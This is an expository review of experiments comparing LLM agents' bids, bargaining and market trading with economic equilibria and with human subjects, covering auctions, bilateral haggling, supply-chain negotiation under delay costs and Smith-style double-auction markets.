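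Some LLM agents also differ from people in the direction of their errors. In second-price auctions, 92 per cent of people's clearly wrong bids were too high, while 81 per cent of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low. Claude's were mostly too high, like people's. GPT-4o's errors did not shrink when it played 15 rounds with a record of earlier results.

### The same bid under different rules

In 2025 Shah and colleagues suggested that the agents' high bids in first-price auctions might reflect risk aversion, and their low bids in second-price auctions a dislike of losses. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) found a simpler pattern, in which GPT-4o bid a similar share of its value in first-, second- and third-price auctions. In a third-price auction the winner pays the third-highest bid, and the equilibrium with three bidders is to bid twice one's value. On average,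 GPT-4o bid 82 per cent of its value in first-price auctions and 88 per cent in each of the other two. With a value of $30, it would therefore bid about $25, $26 and $26, when the correct bids are $20, $30 and $60.

So GPT-4o hardly responded to the payment rule. A habit of bidding a little below value is enough to explain why bids were too high in one auction and too low in another, without assuming any attitude to risk. The written plans fit this explanation. In second-price auctions, the most common plan across four older models was to bid just under the value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays her own bid. When a plan named an amount, the agent's bid almost always matched it.

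The dominant strategy is the same for cautious and bold bidders, so telling an agent to be cautious or bold should not change its bids. But agents told to be risk-averse bid $4.71 below value on average, compared with $2.67 below without that instruction. When told to seek risk, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $8.40 above value.

### Why a clock helps

In an ascending clock auction, the price starts at zero and rises in small steps. At each step, every remaining bidder decides whether to stay or leave for good. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the final rival dropped out. This is another form of the second-price auction, and a bidder should stay until the price reaches her value.

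Suppose a bidder values the item at $30 and the price is $25. If she leaves now, she gets nothing. If she stays and plans to leave at $30, the worst outcome is that she gets nothing. Above $30, staying can gain her nothing and may cost her money. She can therefore decide when to leave without thinking about her rivals.

She can't use this shortcut with a sealed bid. Her worst result from bidding $30 is a profit of zero, while her best result from bidding $25 is a profit of nearly $30, if her rivals bid almost nothing. To see that $30 is still the better bid, she has to hold her rivals' bids fixed and compare the two bids case by case, as in the table above. Shengwu Li formalised this difference in 2017 and called auctions like the clock auction "obviously strategy-proof".

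GPT-4o's error fell from 10.7 per cent with sealed bids to 0.8 per cent with an open clock, where bidders learn when others leave, and 0.5 per cent with a closed clock, where they don't. Zhu and colleagues also used a closed clock, with values from zero to $49. Gemma, an open model from Google, raised its average bid from $5.30 below value to 30 cents below. GPT-4o raised its average from $3.30 below to 50 cents below, while Gemini and Claude improved less. A closed clock reveals nothing about rivals, so the agents weren't simply using extra information.

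The comparison slightly overstates the clock auction's advantage. The winner never has to drop out, so researchers can record only the losers' exit prices, and losers tend to have lower values and less room to err. With three bidders and independent, evenly spread values, the losers' values average three-quarters of the overall average. That could explain a drop of about a quarter in the error, but GPT-4o's error fell by more than 90 per cent.

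Changing the wording can achieve part of the same effect. When Zhu and colleagues added a sentence explaining that the bid determines whether you win, not what you pay, the average miss fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Explaining what happens after a winning or losing bid reduced it to $1.29. Asking the agents to predict their rivals' behaviour made them worse, which makes sense because the best bid in this auction doesn't depend on what rivals do. None of the 600 plans written after the sentence about winning and paying repeated its point, so an agent's explanation is a poor guide to whether its bidding has improved.

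### Newer models

The errors have almost disappeared in the textbook auctions. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the second-price auction, and the models' bids differed from the best bid by an average of 3 cents. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) adds a small comparison of two Llama models. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly its value in all 30 trials, while the older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so once. The outcome was efficient every time with both models, so measuring only efficiency would have missed the difference. In the first run, the software picked up the wrong number from Llama 4 Scout's reply, which made that model seem to bid badly too.

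An agent can get a perfect second-price score by copying the value from its prompt, so GPT-5-mini's first-price result, which required bidding below its value by the right amount, is more convincing. But (n − 1)/n is a standard formula that was surely in the model's training data. One way to check for recall is to reword the rules. When Zhu and colleagues described the second-price payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5 went from perfect bidding to an average miss of $8.70. In 145 of its plans, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a *first-price* auction instead of the second-price auction it was in. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average miss rose from 12 cents to $2.24, and the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. So at least some near-perfect scores depend on the rules being described in a familiar way.

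In the clock auction, GPT-5-mini stated the dominant strategy correctly but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so there were no bids to score.

### When rivals matter

In common-value auctions, GPT-5-mini's errors are still large, at 30.2 per cent under the first-price rule and 14.8 per cent under the second-price rule. But these errors are distances from an equilibrium, and the best bid against actual rivals may differ. In the example with two amounts, the bidder who has seen $2 should bid $4 if her rival always bids double the amount he has seen. If he instead adds $2.50 to that amount, she should bid no more than $3.50, because she would lose money whenever she won.

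Losing money on average is a clearer sign of a mistake, because a bidder can always avoid it by bidding zero. In first-price common-value auctions, winning GPT-4o bidders lost an average of $2.54 with four bidders and $5.55 with seven, and no winner made a profit with seven. Kagel and Levin found in 1986 that people's losses also grew with the number of bidders. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* also found that ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents systematically deviated from equilibrium in common-value auctions against simulated people.

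An agent can bid badly because it misjudges its rivals or because it miscalculates the best bid. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) tested only the calculation by giving six small reasoning models the estimated chance of winning at each possible bid. When they had room to finish their reasoning, five of the six closed 91 to 100 per cent of the earnings gap between a model that did no reasoning and an exact calculator. Even small models can therefore choose a good bid when they are given the chances of winning.

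Agents react to rules that change what their rivals can do. Shah and colleagues ran a simplified eBay auction in which bidders could raise their bids over ten periods. With a fixed closing time, the winner made the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. Under a rule that extended the auction whenever a late bid changed the leader, this happened in 2 of 30. Real bidders also bid late more often on eBay, which had a fixed closing time, than on Amazon's early auction site, which extended auctions after late bids, but the models' training data may well have included that finding.

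*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sets a much harder task, with hidden customer preferences, rivals that adapt and sudden shifts in demand. The best of 11 leading models earned less than a third of the profit possible with hindsight. Not all of this shortfall is error, because no real bidder has hindsight. But the agents that learned fastest before a shift in demand were typically the slowest to revise what they had learned after it.

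## How well do LLM agents bargain when values are private?

When one buyer and one seller haggle over a price, each tries to work out the other's limit while hiding their own, and neither has a bid that is best whatever the other does. Some deals will fail, so we need to know how many deals that would benefit both sides rational bargainers would miss before we count those failures against LLM agents.

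### Why rational bargainers miss good trades

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple version of the problem in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to be anything between $0 and $1, and each side knows only its own number. Both write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two; otherwise they don't trade.

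Honesty would realise every gain, but it would not last. Against sellers who ask exactly their cost, a buyer with a value of $0.80 earns 16 cents on average by bidding $0.80 and 21 cents by bidding $0.53, because a lower bid also lowers the price. Sellers have the same reason to exaggerate their costs. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, both sides shade their prices:

buyer's bid = 2v/3 + 1/12

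seller's ask = 2c/3 + 1/4

To check the buyer's half, suppose sellers follow their rule. Their asks are then spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12, so a bid of b succeeds with a chance of 3/2 · (b − 1/4). The asks it beats average (b + 1/4)/2, and the price is halfway between the ask and b, so she pays 3b/4 + 1/16 on average. Her expected profit is

3/2 · (b − 1/4) · (v − 3b/4 − 1/16)

which is largest at b = 2v/3 + 1/12. The seller's half works the same way.

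With these strategies, the bid reaches the ask only if v − c is at least 1/4. A buyer with a value of $0.80 bids about $0.62. A seller with a cost of $0.50 asks about $0.58, and they trade at $0.60. But a seller with a cost of $0.60 asks $0.65, so there is no deal, even though neither side has made a mistake and a trade would have given them a combined gain of $0.20.

The loss is easy to add up. A positive gap d between value and cost has density 1 − d, so the largest possible surplus averages

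∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6

If only gaps of at least 1/4 lead to trade, the integral starts at 1/4 and comes to 9/64. Rational bargainers therefore realise 27/32, or about 84 per cent, of the possible surplus. Only 9/16 of the profitable pairs trade, or about 56 per cent. This share is lower than the share of surplus because the missed deals are the ones with small gains. The game has other equilibria. In one, both sides expect a price of $0.50, refuse anything else, and realise 75 per cent of the surplus.

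Better rules could recover the rest only at someone's expense. In a second-price auction, bidders are honest because their own bids don't set the price they pay. Applying the same principle to both sides of a trade would mean charging the buyer the seller's stated cost and paying the seller the buyer's stated value. Both would then be honest, and every worthwhile trade would happen. But if the buyer's value is $0.80 and the seller's cost is $0.50, the buyer pays $0.50 and the seller receives $0.80, so somebody else has to supply the other $0.30. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that if the two ranges overlap, so that nobody knows beforehand whether a trade is worthwhile, no procedure can realise every gain without outside money or making someone take part at an expected loss. The theorem covers ten rounds of haggling as well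 as a single sealed bid. They also showed that in the uniform case, no procedure that avoids both can produce an average gain above 9/64.

### Five models haggle over second-hand goods

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the three experiments considered here. Its agents bargained over products from Craigslist and Amazon listings. The seller posted a price, the buyer replied, and they alternated for up to ten rounds. Agents could mention prices in messages, but they could make a binding offer only by calling a software function. Either side could walk away, in which case both earned nothing.

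In an example from the paper, a used laptop is worth $1,200 to the buyer and $900 to the seller. The seller lists it at $1,400, and the buyer offers $950. The seller comes down to $1,150, then accepts the buyer's next offer of $1,050. Each side gains $150, half of the $300 surplus.

The tournament used five leading models of 2025. Each played both roles against all five, including itself, over the same 600 items, for a total of 25 pairings and 15,000 negotiations. A profitable deal was possible for 400 of the 600 items, and the table covers those. Bergemann and colleagues sort the items into five tiers by the agent's own value or cost, and "spread" is the gap between a model's best and worst share across those tiers.

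| Per cent | Deals as buyer | Share as buyer | Spread as buyer | Deals as seller | Share as seller | Spread as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0 | 47.2 | 6.1 | 95.6 | 77.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7 | 44.9 | 6.0 | 91.7 | 72.6 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0 | 34.1 | 12.5 | 95.2 | 57.7 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.4 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 92.1 | 49.6 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4 | 24.3 | 12.8 | 94.9 | 57.6 | 6.6 |

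The uniform case is the wrong benchmark for these deal rates, which are far above its 56 per cent. For a Craigslist item posted at $200, the program draws the seller's cost from between $60 and $90 and the buyer's value from between $40 and $210. A fixed price of $90 would cover every seller's cost, close 89 per cent of the profitable deals and realise 98 per cent of the surplus, so private information need not reduce the surplus much on such an item. However, the agents did not know these ranges and could look up only the item's past high and low prices.

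OpenAI's o3 got better prices and closed more deals than the other models, though a tough bargainer might be expected to close fewer. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then conceded faster than any of them. As a buyer, it conceded slowest. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and spent the fewest rounds bargaining, and it came last on both prices and deals. In a study of over 25 million eBay negotiations that Bergemann and colleagues cite, more patient human buyers also paid less.

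Five models are too few to show that the high opening caused the result. The prompt also advised every agent to open aggressively and make smaller and smaller concessions, so the ranking partly reflects how well each model followed that advice. The expected trade-off did occur with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which as a seller conceded least, took 72.6 per cent of the surplus and closed the fewest deals.

In the other 200 cases the seller's cost exceeded the buyer's value, so any deal meant a loss for someone. Agents rarely made such deals, except when selling to o3. GPT-4.1 closed a loss-making sale to o3 in 23 of the 200 cases (11.5 per cent) and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 19 (9.5 per cent). When o3 sold to itself there were none. Whether an agent stays within its limit therefore depends partly on its opponent, and a test with a single mild opponent would miss this.

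### What training changed

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in two stages. In the first, the models learned to imitate negotiations that a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself. The second stage used reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earned a higher reward more likely. The model played each situation against GPT-4.1 eight times, and training compared each attempt's reward with the average of the eight.

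The table gives results against GPT-4.1. Each cell contains the deal rate, the share of surplus in completed deals, and their product, which counts a failed deal as a share of zero.

| Deals / share / product, per cent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B as buyer | 70.0 / 22.4 / 16 | 86.3 / 40.8 / 35 | 69.8 / 20.4 / 14 |
| 8B as seller | 80.0 / 32.5 / 26 | 70.3 / 60.6 / 43 | 78.3 / 31.7 / 25 |
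| 14B as buyer | 97.3 / 23.3 / 23 | 71.8 / 44.8 / 32 | 95.5 / 22.0 / 21 |
| 14B as seller | 97.3 / 39.4 / 38 | 49.3 / 58.0 / 29 | 99.0 / 40.2 / 40 |

Imitation made the agents hold out for better terms. In three of the four rows, this raised their average share, even with failed deals included. The 14B seller held out for too much and failed to close half of its profitable deals, so its average share fell from 38 to 29 per cent. Reinforcement learning then reversed nearly all of these changes.

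Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. It consisted of points for well-formed function calls and orderly offers, plus the agent's share of the surplus if it made a deal and zero if it didn't. An agent that holds out for 60 per cent of the surplus and succeeds half the time averages 30 points from its share, while one that settles for 35 per cent every time averages 35. A deal at a loss also scored zero, the same as walking away. The smaller seller's record fits this. When no profitable deal existed, it sold to GPT-4.1 at a loss in 4 per cent of cases before training, 0.5 per cent after imitation and 4 per cent again at the end. Against o3-mini, which it had not faced in training, it ended up selling at a loss in 6.5 per cent of such cases.

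But a bias towards closing deals can't be the whole explanation, because the 8B buyer ended up with fewer deals and a smaller share of each. The surplus part of the reward measures the product in the table, and reinforcement learning lowered that product in three rows out of four. Perhaps the points for format and orderly offers rose enough to compensate, or perhaps the training worked badly, which would not be surprising in a self-described pilot study.

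Imitation also made the buyers' results more consistent across price tiers. Against o3-mini, it raised the 8B buyer's share of the surplus on its lowest-value items from 1.8 to 31.5 per cent, and narrowed the gap between its best and worst tiers from 24.5 to 8.8 percentage points. The buyer had probably learned to make offers in proportion to its value, since memorising prices would not have produced this improvement against a new opponent. Reinforcement learning removed this gain too.

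### Bargaining when delay is costly

That tournament had no penalty for taking ten rounds instead of two. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) added a cost of delay and calculated an equilibrium to compare the agents with. A shop negotiates with a supplier over how many units to buy and how much to pay in total. Each unit costs $30 to make, and the shop sells it for $60. The shop knows whether demand will be high, about 80 units, or low, about 40, while the supplier knows only that the two are equally likely. The best order is 80 units when demand is high, which creates a surplus of about $2,161, and 40 units when demand is low, which creates about $961.

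A profitable deal always exists here, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not imply that any loss is unavoidable, and failure to agree is wasteful. Private information still matters because a buyer with high demand would like to pretend to have low demand and pay less.

Delay shrinks the gains. If π is an agent's profit and the deal comes in round τ, the agent's payoff is

U = π · δ^(τ − 1)

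where δ is its patience. A profit of $1,000 agreed in round 3 is worth $810 to an agent with a δ of 0.9 and $160 to one with a δ of 0.4. The prompt tells both agents both values of δ and instructs them to maximise U.

The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes the best offers it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly from the other's actions. Feng, Lai and Lu (2015) derived the equilibrium for the case where the seller makes the first offer, and Liang and Xu derived it for the case where the buyer does. In equilibrium, the two sides agree in round 1 if the buyer opens and by round 2 if the seller opens, for an average of 1.25 rounds.

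In the main block, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained against copies of themselves in 2,160 negotiations. They reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of them and realised 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus before discounting. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, so only 66.2 per cent was left after discounting, compared with 96.4 per cent in equilibrium. People in a similar experiment by Davis and Hyndman (2021) also agreed at high rates, but with limited delay. For an LLM agent, the penalty for delay exists only as a number in its prompt, since a round takes seconds, and Liang and Xu describe it as a stress test. It still tests whether the agents act on the payoff they were given, and on the whole they bargained as though delay reduced that payoff much less than the prompt said.

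Some of the extra rounds come from the agents' opening offers. Buyers who opened asked for 77.8 units on average with high demand and 41.6 with low demand, close to the best orders of 80 and 40. Sellers who opened proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two, which suits neither kind of buyer. In equilibrium, the seller opens with an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts and a low-demand buyer counters with a smaller order.

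The agents also underreacted to patience when dividing the surplus. Shares moved in the direction equilibrium predicts but stayed much closer to an even split. When the seller was much more patient, LLM buyers got 40 per cent of the surplus, compared with about 13 per cent in equilibrium. When the buyer was much more patient, they got 71 per cent, compared with about 91 per cent. Patience, the kind of buyer, who made the first offer and the strength of the model together explained only 15 per cent of the variation in buyers' shares.

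Loss-making deals came mostly from two older, non-reasoning models. When GPT-4o-mini negotiated with itself, one side made a loss in 36.2 per cent of cases. The rate was 20.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B and below 2 per cent for six of the other seven models. In one case, a buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units and expected a small profit. This was the full retail price of $60 per unit, so the buyer would have made no profit even if it had sold every unit. Because demand was uncertain, its expected revenue was $2,160.63, which meant an expected loss of $239.37.

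### The top earner was furthest from equilibrium

A model's share against a copy of itself shows how it favours one role over the other but doesn't measure how well it bargains. Liang and Xu therefore also matched the three companies' strongest models against each other in both roles. The benchmark share was 45.2 per cent for buyers and 54.8 per cent for sellers.

| | Share as buyer | Distance from benchmark | Share as seller | Distance from benchmark |
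|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7 | +21.5 | 47.9 | −6.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.7 | +9.5 | 43.3 | −11.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 60.2 | +15.0 | 27.3 | −27.5 |

All three buyers got more than the equilibrium share, so Gemini 3 Pro, which earned the most, was necessarily the furthest from the benchmark, although Liang and Xu call this counterintuitive. All three sellers got less than the equilibrium share, so Gemini, which again earned the most, was the closest.

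As in the common-value auctions, distance from equilibrium does not measure error. These sellers conceded more than equilibrium sellers would, and a buyer should ask for more from a seller who concedes easily. Gemini claimed 82 to 92 per cent of the surplus in its first offers, whereas GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering costs, and Qwen3-Max as a seller tended to add a margin to its cost. Judging whether Gemini bargained well would require calculating the best reply to these particular opponents.

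The shares in the table also leave out delay, which the agents were supposed to take into account. When Gemini sold to Qwen3-Max, the two took 4.7 rounds on average, and only 51.8 per cent of the surplus remained after discounting. When Qwen3-Max sold to Gemini, they took 2.35 rounds and kept 71.3 per cent. So the delay offset some of what Gemini gained by holding out as a seller.

Within one family, the stronger model did better in both roles. GPT-5.2 got 52.3 per cent when buying from GPT-5-mini and 64.8 per cent when selling to it. Stronger agents also got better prices in Anthropic's office markets, where agents traded employees' real belongings. Strength was a poor guide to results across companies. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's strongest model in the study, was the weakest seller of the three. These habits did not come mainly from persuasive language, since the companies' models still ranked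 in the same order when Liang and Xu let the agents exchange only numbers.

### People and LLM agents in the same game

Neither of these experiments included people. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people, two language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and a purpose-built program play the same trading game. They first released the study in September 2025 and used model versions from May 2024. The results are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but the comparison of bargaining styles is still useful.

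Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players take turns proposing a swap, such as nine green chips for ten blue ones, and the other two accept or refuse. The game ends after nine proposals. Human players were paid the value they had gained. People played only with other people, and each type of agent played only with its own type.

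The program is a Bayesian agent, meaning that it keeps a probability for every possible set of rival values and updates these probabilities after each reply. If a player refuses four green chips, worth $2.00, for five of its blue ones, the program rules out blue values below $0.40 for that player, since it assumes that rivals accept any profitable offer. It then proposes the swap with the highest expected gain.

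This often means making offers that fail. For example, suppose a player values blue chips at $0.90 and knows nothing yet about the other two players. If she offers ten green chips for ten blue, she has about a 69 per cent chance of gaining $4.00, for an average of $2.77. If she offers nine green, she has a 63 per cent chance of gaining $4.50, for an average of $2.82. She should make the second offer, even though it will be refused more than a third of the time.

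Qian and colleagues measured the total gain as a percentage of the maximum that a planner who knew all the values could achieve without leaving anyone worse off. No bargaining procedure can be expected to reach that maximum. Depending on the number of colours, the Bayesian agents reached 74 to 80 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42 to 45 per cent. With three colours, people reached 59 per cent and GPT-4o reached 62 per cent.

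People and GPT-4o reached this result differently, however. People tended to ask for as many chips as they offered, even though they were strangers with nothing to gain from a reputation for fairness. The LLM agents often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and they proposed trades at a loss to themselves more often than people did. Other LLM agents accepted most of these offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and had many offers refused.

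The design hides how much GPT-4o could lose through such generosity. When GPT-4o gives chips away to another GPT-4o, one agent's loss is the other's gain, and the group's total doesn't change. Against a Bayesian agent, the same offers would help a competitor at GPT-4o's expense. This is a prediction, because the experiment included no mixed groups, but it is hard to see how it could be wrong for swaps that lose the proposer money outright.

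GPT-4o's early deals also kept it from making later ones. In one example from the study, a player swaps nine red chips for nine blue and gains $1.80. On the next turn, the player is offered ten blue for ten red, a trade worth $2.00, but has only one red chip left. Qian and colleagues call this forced regret and found high rates of it among the LLM agents. Having the model generate several proposals and choose between them did not improve the results much.

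### Different measures, different winners

Gemini 2.5 Flash appears in two of the three studies, with opposite results. It was the weakest buyer in the tournament, but in the supply-chain game it kept 79.3 per cent of the surplus after discounting, the best result of all nine models and far ahead of some newer ones. Settling quickly lowers a score based on one agent's share against a tougher opponent, but raises a score based on what two copies keep between them when delay reduces the surplus.

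| Agent | Strong on | Weak on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | surplus left after delay: 79.3 per cent, highest of nine | share as buyer: 24.3 per cent, lowest of five |
| Qwen3-Max | surplus before delay: 98.7 per cent, with every deal closed | surplus left after delay: 50.8 per cent, lowest of nine |
| GPT-4.1 as seller | steadiness across price tiers: a spread of 3.8 points, smallest of five | sales at a loss when no good deal existed: 2.3 per cent, highest of five |
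| Gemini 2.5 Pro as seller | share: 72.6 per cent, second of five | deals closed: 91.7 per cent, lowest of five |

The deal rate is the crudest of these measures because it counts a missed gain of $1 the same as a missed gain of $100. Chatterjee and Samuelson's bargainers, for example, miss nearly half of the profitable deals but lose only a sixth of the surplus. Total surplus accounts for the size of each gain but not for who gets it, and an agent's share depends heavily on its opponent. In the tournament, o3's share as a buyer was 61.8 per cent against DeepSeek-V3 and 32.3 per cent against itself.

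Bergemann and colleagues treat steadiness across price tiers as a sign of skill, because o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took a similar share whether their values were low or high. The evidence is mixed, since DeepSeek-V3 as a buyer was almost as steady at a much lower share, and GPT-4.1 as a seller was the steadiest of all while taking 19 points less than o3. The tiers also differ in how much surplus there is to bargain over. A buyer with a low value usually has little, so conceding $5 may cost half of it, while the same $5 barely changes the share on an expensive item. A steady share could also come from a simple habit, such as always opening at half the listed price, so it does not establish that the agent is pursuing profit.

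## Do markets of LLM agents reach the competitive price?

One buyer and one seller can settle on any price between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. When many traders compete, theory predicts a single price. In Smith's market of 11 buyers and 11 sellers, that price was $2.00, and his students came close to it within five rounds.

In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, Jia and Yuan (2024) reported that a language model could not do the same. They gave each of the 22 cards to a separate ChatGPT-4 session and ran the market once.

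| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average price | $2.04 | $2.20 | $2.11 | $2.12 | $2.02 |
| Price dispersion, as reported | 4.17 | 20.00 | 11.33 | 11.83 | 2.67 |

Jia and Yuan concluded that LLMs lacked the capacity to reach equilibrium, because dispersion rose and fell without a trend. Their results support a milder conclusion, since the average price was always within 20 cents of $2.00, every round had five or six trades, and prices were closest to $2.00 in the last round. The final dispersion was lower than the students' 3.5, but the two figures are probably different measures. Each of Jia and Yuan's figures, converted to dollars and multiplied by the number of trades, comes to a whole number of cents (50 cents over six trades in round 1, for example), which suggests that they averaged the distances from $2.00.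 Smith's α squares the distances before averaging them, so it would be the same or higher for the same prices. A single run is also too little to show a trend or the lack of one. Jia and Yuan attributed the result to the models' inability to learn from feedback, but they did not test that explanation.

### Three newer models in Smith's market

Struski and colleagues ran the same market ten times each with GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used a stricter order book than Jia and Yuan, who recorded whatever prices the agents posted and matched them when a bid and an ask crossed. Struski and colleagues accepted a quote only if it improved on the standing one, and they stopped each round after 300 turns. The table shows each model's average over its ten runs next to the results of Smith's single session.

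| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α, Smith's students | 11.8 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| α, GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| α, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 22.1 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 15.6 |
| α, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 20.6 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 28.1 |
| Trades, Smith's students | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Trades, GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
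| Trades, GPT-5.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Trades, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Efficiency (per cent), GPT-5.4 mini | 79 | 86 | 89 | 89 | 91 |
| Efficiency (per cent), GPT-5.4 | 47 | 59 | 56 | 36 | 67 |
| Efficiency (per cent), Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83 | 70 | 66 | 58 | 72 |

Only GPT-5.4 mini followed the human pattern. Its average price fell from $2.33 to $2.13, price dispersion shrank, and efficiency rose. But its fifth-round prices were still about as dispersed as the students' first-round prices. Gemini's markets ended with fewer trades and more price dispersion than they started with.

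GPT-5.4's average price in round 1 was exactly $2.00, but random prices would also average $2.00 in this symmetric market, and the traders realised less than half of the possible surplus. They made about three trades a round. Trades between the three best pairs would have produced $6.00, or 80 per cent of the maximum surplus, but GPT-5.4 averaged 53 per cent over the five rounds. The low number of trades therefore explains only part of the shortfall. Either weaker pairs often traded in place of the best ones, or some runs had hardly any trades while others had plenty.

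### One cent at a time

Most of the agents' quotes improved on the standing quote by one cent, the smallest step possible. This keeps almost all of the potential profit for the trader who makes the quote, but a rival can beat it with another cent. At one cent per turn, the 300 turns in a round can narrow the spread by at most $3.00.

A trader can end the process at any time by accepting the other side's standing price, which is called crossing the spread. Gemini's agents typically did so when the spread was about $0.50, while GPT-5.4's agents nearly always waited until it was close to zero.

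The following invented round uses GPT-5.4's habits.

1. A seller with a cost of $1.50 opens at $3.00.
2. A buyer with a value of $2.25 bids the full $2.25. Six sellers could now accept and make a profit. The one with a cost of $0.75 would earn $1.50.
3. Nobody accepts. Sellers ask $2.99, then $2.98, while the four buyers with higher values raise the bid by a cent when their turns come. About half of the turns change nothing, because the trader drawn already holds the standing quote or could beat it only at a loss.
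4. After about 160 turns the quotes meet near $2.45. The buyer with a value of $2.75 buys from the seller with a cost of $2.00, for a surplus of $0.75.
5. A new spread of $0.60 opens and takes about 130 turns to close. The $3.25 buyer buys from the $1.25 seller, for a surplus of $2.00.
6. The round ends at turn 300.

The total surplus is $2.75, or 37 per cent of the possible $7.50. The remaining traders could have made four more profitable trades, worth $4.75 in total, starting with the $3.00 buyer and the $0.75 seller. GPT-5.4's worst round averaged 2.2 trades and 36 per cent of the possible surplus.

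The seller with a cost of $0.75 passes up a $1.50 profit by not accepting the $2.25 bid, but waiting seems to carry little risk. The bid stays in the book until a seller takes it or a buyer beats it, so the seller can try for more and accept later. However, the seller gets only about one turn in 22, so a rival may take the bid or the round may end before the seller can act again. If every seller waits for the same reason, the bid goes unfilled for a long time and everyone loses.

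The agents were not given the turn limit at the start, which partly excuses their performance. But the market history in their prompts numbered every turn, so from round 2 onwards they could have inferred when the previous round ended. GPT-5.4's number of trades still did not increase steadily from then on.

### Opening offers, and buyers who give way

The first offer in a session also affected traders who had no reason to follow it. Sellers have to undercut a standing ask, so their quotes depend on it, but buyers are free to open with a low bid and raise it later. With GPT-5.4, the side that responded to the opening offer almost always quoted its exact reservation price, as the $2.25 buyer does in the example, which leaves it no profit if the quote is accepted. With GPT-5.4 mini, the pattern was partly reversed, and in some runs the opening side quoted its reservation price.

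GPT-5.4 mini's buyers and sellers also behaved differently. Over 90 per cent of the sellers' improvements were one-cent steps, while nearly 40 per cent of the buyers' were larger than 25 cents. Sellers submitted about three times as many orders as buyers, who often declined to bid. When buyers did bid, they were much more likely to trade.

GPT-5.4 mini's markets probably worked better because its buyers raised their bids in large steps, which left time for more trades. This also cost the buyers money, since the average price was above the competitive level of $2.00 in every round. Supply and demand are mirror images in this market, so the difference between buyers and sellers must come from the model or from the wording of the two roles. The result also makes cartels harder to identify, because sellers got above-competitive prices with no evidence of collusion.

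Gemini was the only one of the three models whose reasoning was visible. Its characteristic words included "strategic", "position" and "maximize" before small improvements in price, and "immediate", "secure" and "guarantee" before it crossed the spread. That fits a trader who thinks first about profit and later about completing the trade, though Struski and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its decision.

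### Is the comparison with people fair?

The human figures come from a single session with no reported efficiency. The trade counts imply that the students realised the full surplus in round 5, when the best LLM markets averaged 91 per cent of it. The students were probably not a lucky group, since prices moved strongly towards equilibrium in eight of Smith's ten tests. The gap between an α of 3.5 and one of 15.6 or 28.1 is too large to dismiss on the grounds that the human sample is small.

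The turn limit is a more serious problem. Smith's rounds ended when bids and offers stopped producing deals, whereas GPT-5.4's ended while its agents' bids and offers were still getting closer. Struski and colleagues accept that a higher limit might allow more trades, but argue that speed matters in itself because a slow market wastes surplus on the way to equilibrium. That is a fair point about real markets, where time costs money, but 300 turns can't be compared with Smith's five to ten minutes, and his students could speak whenever they liked instead of waiting to be selected.

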